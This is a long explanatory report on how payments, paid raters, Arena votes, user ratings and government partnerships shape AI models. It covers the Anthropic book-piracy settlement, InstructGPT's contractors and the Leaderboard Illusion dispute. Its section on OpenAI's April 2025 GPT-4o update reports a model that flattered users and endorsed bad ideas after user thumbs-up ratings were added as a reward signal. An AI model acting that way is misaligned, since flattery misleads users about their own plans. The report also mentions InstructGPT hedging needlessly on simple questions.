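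No public count by country or individual language seems to exist, so nobody outside the case can say how many Italian, Hindi or Icelandic books the settlement left out. A book's language also doesn't reliably indicate its country, since the English works include books from Britain, India and Nigeria.

### Foreign and unregistered works

Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who asked the court to widen the class. Lea Bishop, a law professor, asked it to consider whether the settlement had unlawfully excluded foreign and unregistered authors.

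The settlement did not exclude foreign works as such, though some coverage of the case says it did. A British author or a German publisher qualified if the book met the registration conditions. In their proposed order, the lawyers for the class argued that the definition did not exclude foreign publishers or authors writing in other languages, because anyone can register a work.

They were right about the law, but their argument is little help to an Italian publisher whose novel never went on sale in America. Copyright protects a book without registration, so the publisher had no obvious reason to register it in the United States. Registration became valuable only when an American company copied the book, and by then it was too late to register.

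Martínez-Olguín's main answer was that people outside the class had no standing to object and kept all their claims, because the settlement released only claims about works on the list. She also accepted Alsup's reasons for using registration, which were that it gave the class common evidence of ownership and access to statutory damages, but she did not repeat the argument that anyone can register. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, and that the order may prompt more of them to sue.

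The right to sue is worth little to most copyright owners whose books are unregistered. They can't claim statutory damages, so they would have to prove how much the copying cost them or how much Anthropic earned from it. The loss from one pirated copy might be the price of one book, unless a court added a licence fee. These owners are in much the same position as newspaper B in the bargaining case.

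The agreement required Anthropic to pay another $3,000 for every work above 500,000 on the list, so including all four million distinct works would have added about $10.5 billion to the settlement. The judge could not order this, since a court can approve or reject a class settlement but cannot rewrite it.

One foreign author's difficulties did persuade the judge to accept a late request to opt out. Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, learned of the settlement the day after the deadline, then had a stroke. She speaks Spanish and could not understand the English notice. She asserted that nobody had provided a translation, although the notice offered a Spanish version by telephone or online. The judge also accepted a late request from her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. Both have joined about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

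The case has made some writers more careful about registration, but registering may not be enough to include them in the next class action. In May 2026 a group of publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and proposed a class that requires an ISBN for books and does not accept an ASIN. This would exclude many self-published e-books, even registered ones.

### Who gets the money

By 16 April 2026, copyright owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 books, or 91.3%. Participation in class actions is often below 10%. Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Reuters that more than 91% of the "authors and publishers" had claimed, but that figure is the share of books, and a book is included if either its author or its publisher files a claim. In autumn 2025, the settlement's administrator had contact details for 97% of the publishers on the list but only 66% of the authors, according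 to Wolters Kluwer. An author can still receive a share if a publisher names them on its claim form, but an author nobody can reach forfeits it. The claim rate is therefore a better guide to how many books will earn a payment than to how many authors will receive one.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, and the judge awarded $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that each claimed book should earn about $3,127 after fees and other costs. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest will follow Anthropic's last instalment, due in September 2027.

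Except for educational books, author and publisher each take half by default. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million before costs. Many authors resent the split because they wrote the books and feel the piracy harmed them most. Bishop also alleged that publishers had inserted themselves into a case they had not brought, with the help of an undisclosed agreement to share legal fees. The Authors Guild disputes her account.

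Publishers have a good legal case for a share of the settlement, because publishing contracts often give them the exclusive right to reproduce a book, which the lawsuit accused Anthropic of violating. The equal split follows a common contract clause on money from copyright suits, and either side can claim a different share if the contract supports it. Authors who have recovered their rights keep the whole payment. Other authors receive half, which is usually a larger share than they get from the sale of a copy.

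Martínez-Olguín approved the distribution plan as fair and rejected a complaint that the special master, who resolves disputes over shares, would favour publishers. She had refused to let Bishop speak at the hearing because Bishop was not a class member. Her order does not discuss in detail whether publishers should share the money at all.

### Payment without weight or a say

The parties' statements leave some doubt about whether the pirated books ever influenced Claude. The authors alleged that they did, and an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), states it as fact. In the agreement, however, Anthropic represents that none of the language models it had released commercially had any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets in their training data. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms for the class, repeated this in *Landmark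 Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). The judge quoted Anthropic's statement without testing it, and the statement does not cover unreleased models.

If the statement is accurate, the settlement pays for copies that Anthropic did not use to train any released model. Anthropic may still have trained those models on the same books, using copies it bought and scanned. Alsup ruled that training on the purchased copies was fair use, so Anthropic owes the authors nothing for it beyond the price of the copies.

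The agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and gives it no licence for future training. Copyright owners can still sue over anything Claude writes or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. But the agreement does not affect how much weight a book has in training, or give authors a say in which values Anthropic teaches its models.

Some objectors asked for more influence. They proposed new licensing schemes, credit for sources in Claude's answers, the deletion of models, and an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled all of these objections because the requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

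## Paid raters, from contractors to hired experts

AI companies pay raters specifically to change how a model behaves, whereas the Anthropic settlement pays authors for copies that may never have affected a released model.

### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model, to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers in sets of four to nine. A ranking of nine answers gives the reward model 36 pairs to learn from, so a small team could supply a lot of preference data.

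OpenAI's researchers chose contractors largely by how often they agreed with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already judged, and they needed roughly 75% agreement to pass. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and those replies had to score about six out of seven. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

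Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, four were Filipino (22%), four were Bangladeshi (22%) and three were American (17%). About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree. Almost 90% also agreed that the pay was fair, though their client conducted the survey.

The contractors could use their own judgement only within OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore prefer a helpful but risky answer in the training data and mark it down in the evaluation, even if their own opinion of it hadn't changed.

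OpenAI's researchers told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT began to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible for this hedging, which OpenAI didn't want.

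Even with shared instructions, the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so the reward model usually learned from one person's choice, with no sign in the data that another contractor might have chosen differently.

### The market for experts

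AI companies now also buy more specialised judgement. Josh Dzieza reported this change in The Verge and *New York Magazine*, in an article that 凤凰网 (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Chatbots trained on ratings like InstructGPT's became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable, except in programming, where a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like.

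The result is often a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam for lawyers. A rubric can be used to score any number of answers to a question, so its author may influence training more than someone who only compares two answers.

Mercor, one of the largest firms in this market, began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for overseas engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. In November 2026 investors valued it at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that more than five million experts in its network are getting paid to train frontier models. Dzieza reports a company figure of about 30,000 professionals working in a given week. Even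 if that number has since grown tenfold, most of the five million are waiting for work at any one time.

The advertised pay can be very high. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys and describes platforms that also place doctors and engineers with AI labs. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) gives $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals.

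Most raters can expect less. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board from AITraining.jobs that tracks these platforms, listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Rates for similar work vary widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, also from AITraining.jobs, lists medians of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents. For English, the language that job listings mention most often, platform medians ranged from $12 to $160. These are advertised rates, which may differ from what raters earn.

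### Raters' working conditions and leverage

Dzieza's report follows Katya, a pseudonymous worker who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. An AI called Melvin interviewed her for Mercor, and she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Managers called the AI company only "the client" and did not explain what the project was for.

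Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the income to rent a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the introductory video call. She accepted because the last job had disappeared so suddenly, and worked until she had to sleep.

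Advisor Perspectives reports that Mercor's contractors also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, although those it spoke to called the pay excellent. Even at the same hourly rate, someone in Katya's position can't leave such a job the way a lawyer with other clients can.

Expert raters may also lose leverage as they teach models their skills. In a passage that Longreads excerpted, Dzieza argues that any particular job will last only until machines can imitate it. A news publisher will have new reporting to sell next month, but a tax accountant who has written a rubric for judging tax returns may have nothing else as valuable to sell. The platforms pay by the hour, so the accountant usually earns nothing more if the client reuses the rubric for years.

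Raters in Kenya, the Philippines and other lower-income countries also can't apply for much of the better-paid work. Of the openings on AITraining.jobs, 96% were remote but only 18% were open worldwide. The listing *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* has a typical restriction. It is open only to residents of 16 countries, none of them in Africa or Asia. Across all countries, the median rate for law, medicine and finance was as low as $12 at Welo Data, compared with $300 at Surge. The job board attributes part of that gap to the two firms hiring in different countries.

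Nash's bargaining model helps explain why the pay can fall so far. Suppose an hour of rating is worth $40 to a client, and a rater in Manila could otherwise earn $4 an hour (both figures are invented). If the client cannot hire anyone else, a deal creates a surplus of $36, and an equal split sets the pay at $22. Now suppose an equally good rater will do the work for $5. The client can get a net benefit of $35 by hiring the second rater, so a deal with the first adds only $1 to what the two sides could get without it, and the pay drops to $4.50.

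The work is worth $40 in both cases. Raters could push the pay back up by refusing low offers together, but they work from home in different countries, often for a client they cannot identify. A scarce specialist with well-paid work elsewhere is in a much stronger position, because the client still has to offer more than that work pays.

Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more clients there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. More clients would help Asian raters only if those clients want to hire locally.

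### Values, guidelines and tasks

Katya's second job involved rating real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English. She had to judge, among other things, whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, and her own values affected what she found polite or patronising. The client specified in its guidelines which qualities she should score. It had also decided to have these conversations rated, and to use someone like Katya instead of someone in Kuala Lumpur.

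Ouyang and colleagues distinguished three influences on InstructGPT: contractors supplied preferences, researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, and OpenAI's customers supplied many of the prompts. About 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model came from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Contractors wrote almost 90% of the prompts for the example answers. More than 96% of the data was in English, so a contractor from Dhaka had very few chances to affect how the model replied in Bengali.

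The choice of tasks may be the least visible of these influences. If nobody asks raters about land disputes in Bangladesh, their opinions on the subject never reach the reward model, even when the guidelines let them choose freely.

### Different groups rating the same answers

To find out how much the raters matter, researchers have to change the people while keeping the tasks and guidelines the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant read five prompts with answers and scored every answer on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Many of the answers were likely to cause disagreement, because all the prompts concerned gender and the model had no safety filtering. Participants gave different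 scores to the same answer in about 85% of cases.

The researchers then trained separate versions of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used DPO, which needs no reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference between the raters | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
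| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's ratings 18% lower | 0.035 less toxic with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' ratings 27% higher | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' ratings 44% higher | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

The large percentages describe people. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but its detailed results report that number for a different quality, sensitivity.) The differences between models are much smaller, between three and five points when scores are converted to a 0–100 scale. All three are statistically significant, but a user would probably struggle to notice them in a single conversation.

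The form that raters fill in, which the client chooses, mattered about as much. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers collapsed the same ratings into agree or disagree. That gap of 0.044 is larger than the one between women's and men's ratings.

The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants thought the original answers were more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. These participants may have been more satisfied with the original style, in which case their ratings would have changed the models less. But GPT-4o-mini's scores may also reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of White liberals. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but the experts could share that standard. A better test would be to have Black and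 conservative users score the finished models.

Members of each group also disagreed a great deal among themselves. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement within the groups about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Hiring more conservatives or more women would therefore shift a model slightly on average, but it would not teach the model a single conservative or female view, because the raters in each group don't share one.

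### Educated liberals or the American South?

A common view is that human feedback makes models think like educated, well-off liberals. Much of the evidence comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

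Their measure of agreement accounts for how far apart the answers are. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second option is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always chooses the fourth scores 0.

OpenAI's pretrained model davinci scored 0.774 for how closely it matched liberals and 0.772 for very conservative people. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the scores were 0.721 and 0.661. Both scores were lower, but the drop was much larger for very conservative people. Davinci matched the poorest Americans better than the richest, while text-davinci-003 matched the richest better.

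Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's trained models resembled InstructGPT's contractors, who were young and mostly had degrees. They did not say that the contractors had caused the shift, since OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. The resemblance is incomplete. American Muslims were among the groups that these models matched less well, although more than a fifth of the surveyed contractors came from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country. OpenAI's instructions or the example answers may explain the models' opinions better than the contractors' own opinions do.

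*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reached a very different result. It tested seven open reward models on 493 of the same survey questions and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 a year also ranked high. Reward models learn directly from raters' feedback, so if that feedback always favoured educated liberals, we would expect these models to show it most clearly.

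The findings conflict less than they appear to, because in the earlier study only OpenAI's trained models favoured educated liberals. AI21's model had also been trained on human feedback, but it still behaved like a pretrained model and matched poorer Americans best. The common account therefore depends heavily on one company's models from 2022 or earlier.

The two studies also tested different kinds of model. Santurkar and colleagues examined finished language models, and OpenAI's had learned from example answers as well as preferences. Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers usually shift a model's opinions more than preference data does, so a finished model can lean in a direction that its reward model does not. The open reward models also learned from different raters, some of which were not human. One of the seven was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by GPT-4.

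The method may account for some of the result. A reward model doesn't answer survey questions, so Elle had it score each possible answer to each question, then turned the scores into percentages using the same exponential function as the Bradley–Terry formula. If the scores are close together, the percentages are nearly equal, and the model will seem to agree with any group whose members are evenly divided.

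A reward model with no preference among a question's four options gives each one 25%. Suppose one group splits 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and another splits 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. By the measure above, the model scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second, even though it has no opinion that either group could share. If less educated or poorer people are more divided on Pew's questions, this would help explain why both pretrained models and reward models seem to match them. The reverse would apply to text-davinci-003, which often put more than 99% on a single option.

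The education finding is also one of Elle's weaker ones. The seven models ranked income groups in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical rankings), but the correlation for education was only 0.42. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results don't describe the reward models that leading labs use now, which outsiders cannot test. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that human feedback pushes every model towards the same group.

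### Experts hired for accuracy

A company that hires doctors at $180 an hour could reply that none of this applies, because it is asking whether a dose is right, and a conservative and a liberal doctor should give the same answer. For much expert work, this is a good reply. A wrong dose, a missed filing deadline or a faulty proof is wrong whoever spots it, and correcting it benefits everyone who uses the model.

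Accuracy often cannot decide between two answers. Suppose a woman of 80 asks a chatbot whether to have a hip operation. One doctor's rubric gives six points for stating the risks correctly and two for recommending the operation. Another doctor's rubric gives the same six points for the risks, but two for asking what the patient most wants to be able to do. If both of the chatbot's draft answers get the risks right, the remaining two points decide which answer training will reward. Those points depend on each doctor's view of how doctors should treat patients. This will happen more often as models get better at facts.

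Similarly, a lawyer who sues police departments and one who defends them may state the law on searches identically but disagree about whether a complete answer must explain how to make a complaint. Foody's description of professional work includes knowing how a particular company does a task according to its policies and its "quality bar". A rater who applies that standard correctly is accurate by a definition the client chose.

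Screening raters can hide differences of opinion. InstructGPT's researchers compared candidates' judgements of which text was sensitive with their own, so a candidate with a different but defensible view of what is offensive would have looked less accurate. Experts don't necessarily agree with each other either. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, which the InstructGPT paper cites, the researchers agreed with each other on the better summary only about 73% of the time.

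What counts as accurate can also depend on where the user lives. A doctor in Boston might reasonably require answers about persistent back pain with numbness to recommend an MRI scan. For someone in rural Kenya, several hours from the nearest scanner, a better answer might explain which symptoms justify the journey. A Kenyan nurse would be well placed to write that criterion, but fewer than one in five of the advertised jobs are open worldwide, so the doctor in Boston is more likely to be asked.

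## Unpaid users, from Arena votes to chat feedback

Millions of people judge AI models without being paid. Many of them do it on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 the site had over 10 million monthly visitors and had collected 82 million votes in total.

A visitor types a prompt, and Arena sends it to two models without naming them. The visitor picks the better answer, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. Arena then reveals which models wrote the answers. If the visitor asks a follow-up question, two new models answer it, with the winning answer as context.

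Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which here gives one score to each model instead of each answer. The formula accounts for the strength of a model's opponents, whereas a simple win rate would overrate a model that had faced weak ones. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

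These votes have weight because developers act on them. LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release.

### From student project to evaluation business

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in May 2023. It also tested models before release. Developers could enter an unreleased model under a codename and see how the public liked it. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 of these pre-release tests in the site's first two years.

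The project became a company in April 2025. That September it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, for AI developers and other businesses. LMArena says customers get a detailed analysis of how people judged their models, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

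By June 2026 Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that customers pay according to use, so the company can't count on that income from year to year. Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which pay their raters.

Arena's voters get free use of leading models, but no money. LMArena argues that this makes the votes better, since people vote only when they care about the answer. That may be true, but not paying voters also means that Arena can't choose who votes, whereas Mercor can recruit a Kenyan nurse if a client wants one.

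Like Reddit, Arena can sell what millions of users contribute and loses nothing when one of them leaves. Angelopoulos compares taking part to democracy, writing that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But unlike citizens in a democracy, Arena's voters have no say in what is done with their votes, even though those votes carry weight.

### The private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few large companies get far more out of these votes than everyone else. It combines several datasets covering two million battles (Arena's word for comparisons between two models) and 243 models from 42 developers.

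Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers also scraped about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it kept naming that company. They acknowledge that this method is approximate. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for models that process images. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

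A company that tests 27 variants can publish only the best score. Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of the 27 will usually be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. If the variants differ in quality, the company also learns which one voters prefer.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much a company gains this way. Its summary of a simulation puts the gain at about 100 points for testing 10 variants, but the detailed discussion puts it at about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the size of the effect depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked themselves. Arena calculated that a company that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

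The researchers also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

Arena is probably right that an advantage due to luck fades as new votes come in. Real differences between variants don't fade, and Arena defends using its votes to find them, saying that a good benchmark should help companies identify their best models. Both sides agree that a developer with several candidates can release the one Arena's voters like most. This gives those voters influence even if the developer never trains on their votes.

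Meta went further with Llama 4. The version it entered on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from Arena reproduced by Willison (2025). Arena promised to update its policies and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

### Who receives the data

Arena's users also supply a steady stream of real questions, which developers find hard to get elsewhere. When a company's model takes part in a battle through the company's own API, the company sees the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore used each developer's share of battles to estimate its share of the data.

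By this estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, or about 0.36% each on average. The 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 68 times the share of a group of leading academic and non-profit labs that included Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI.

Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% by its own count and accused the paper of leaving out models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues count those models as open-weight, and their two open categories total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

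The gap between developers comes partly from private variants, which also collect prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena says it favours the best models, whoever makes them, because users come to try those. That policy is sensible for a popular website, but it also gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

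The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A company with its own API saw every prompt sent to its model. A developer whose model ran on somebody else's servers didn't see the prompts directly, but could ask Arena for 20% of the data from its model's battles.

### What the data can do for a model

To measure the value of this data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on example answers, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena: 0%, 30% or 70%. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o chose the winner.

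| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. General knowledge did not improve, which suggests the model got better at what Arena's users ask for and not better overall.

Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment. The researchers answer that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's own, but that figure comes from models in general, and the correlation may be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena material. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the users' questions from the effect of the answers that came with them. It is good evidence that training on Arena data changes a model, but weaker evidence of how many places a company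 could climb on the real leaderboard.

A developer can also prepare for questions it has already seen. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Roughly 30% of prompts each month are not new, according to LMArena's figures, though LMArena says no company can plan for the 70% or so that are.

### A competitor's complaint, and the new rules

The paper's first author and several others worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere sells models that compete with those of OpenAI and Google. These researchers disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing their own model, Aya Expanse, less often than proprietary ones. Other contributors came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Arena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for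 OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the paper's choice of comparisons, but Arena has at least as much at stake because its business depends on looking neutral.

Arena accepted some of the criticism. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that developers may test several variants before release. If a model was tested anonymously and then released, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is stricter than Arena's first proposal, which would have applied only when a company tested more than 10 models at once. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

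The researchers' most important request was that Arena publish every score, including those of variants a company drops. The policy doesn't require this. Arena still gives developers the results of anonymous tests privately, and it sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, as long as its systems have capacity. It also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models, after removing personal data.

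### Who the voters are

Arena publishes a fair amount about what its users ask but very little about who they are. Between late May and July 2025, users wrote prompts in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half of the prompts were in English (LMArena, 2025). The mix of languages can change quickly. Singh and colleagues report that Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, although only about 3% of the world's people speak it. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024 and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

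When LMArena released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, the main fields it described covered the text, the vote and the type of question, but not the voter's country, age or job. As with books, the language of a prompt doesn't reliably show which country it came from, so researchers can't use the data to check whether Nigerian and British voters prefer different answers, or to give underrepresented countries more weight.

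LMArena describes its users as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. Their questions suggest a technical crowd. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena's rankings for different occupations sort prompts by subject, according to its help pages, so a legal question may come from a lawyer or from a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit, and the two may want quite different answers.

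Data from a rival, Scale AI's Scale Labs, suggest that the difference matters. Scale Labs looked at what professionals ask chatbots about their own fields and classed 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts as highly difficult. It also found a clear gap between their health questions and other users'. A ranking that mixes the two groups will mostly reflect the larger one.

### Conversations inside commercial chatbots

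Arena's visitors at least know they are evaluating models. People who use ChatGPT or Claude at home are usually trying to get something done, but their conversations and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also be used for training.

Whether a company trains on a user's chats depends largely on the type of account. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, unless the user switched this off. It excluded business accounts and the API by default. In August 2025, Anthropic adopted a similar division. It asked people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats, with the setting on by default. If they agreed, it would keep those chats for up to five years. The change did not affect customers on commercial terms. Google promised its Workspace business customers that it would not train its general models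 on their data without permission, but it could use conversations from personal Gemini accounts.

Companies with procurement departments thus have their exclusion from training written into a contract, while individuals have to rely on a setting that many never open. OpenAI warned users who had opted out that it might still train on a whole conversation if they rated an answer in it.

These defaults affect whose habits a model learns. A law student on a free account contributes data by default, while a lawyer on a firm's business account contributes only if the firm agrees. Differences between countries add to the skew. If 40% of people in one country use a chatbot and 4% do in another of the same size, and users in both use and rate it equally often, the first country supplies ten times as many ratings (these figures are invented). Some countries supply almost none. OpenAI and Anthropic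 have not offered their chatbots in Russia or mainland China, so people there have had far less chance to influence ChatGPT through its own feedback buttons than through Arena.

### When OpenAI gave user ratings more weight

Such ratings can make a model flatter its users, as happened in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

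In its account the following month, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Someone who has just described a business plan is more likely to give a thumbs-up to praise than to a list of reasons the plan will fail.

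The effect of user ratings is hard to isolate in this episode because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also offered its explanation as an early assessment. Still, the company had every detail of the training and named user ratings as a likely contributor.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

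## Government language partnerships, beginning with Iceland and OpenAI

Iceland's government decided to supply data to improve ChatGPT's Icelandic. Icelanders could hardly have improved it through the feedback buttons. About 350,000 people speak the language and most of them also know English, so they supply few ratings, and an AI company gains few customers by serving them better.

From 2019, Iceland's language programme paid universities, companies and public institutions to collect Icelandic text, translations and voice recordings and to build tools such as spell-checkers. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs explains in *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) that the programme published everything under licences that let anyone use it for free, including for commercial products.

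In May 2022 Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, then Iceland's president, led a delegation to the United States to promote this material. Iceland Monitor's *Icelandic needs a presence in the digital arena to survive* (2022) lists Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies he met. He said they were impressed by the language database, which held over three million sentences. More than 30,000 people had helped with the project in some way. The delegation also met Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*, a press release from 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4.

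### What Iceland supplied

OpenAI worked mainly with Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company. Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, assembled 40 volunteers to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how volunteers gave the model a prompt, chose the best of four answers, and edited it into an ideal one.

OpenAI calls this RLHF, but the volunteers produced example answers through their edits as well as preference data through their choices. Example answers tend to shift a model's behaviour more.

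OpenAI also says that the method produces results with just 100 examples. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. The difference reflects the models more than the method, because GPT-4 was already fairly proficient in Icelandic and GPT-3 was not.

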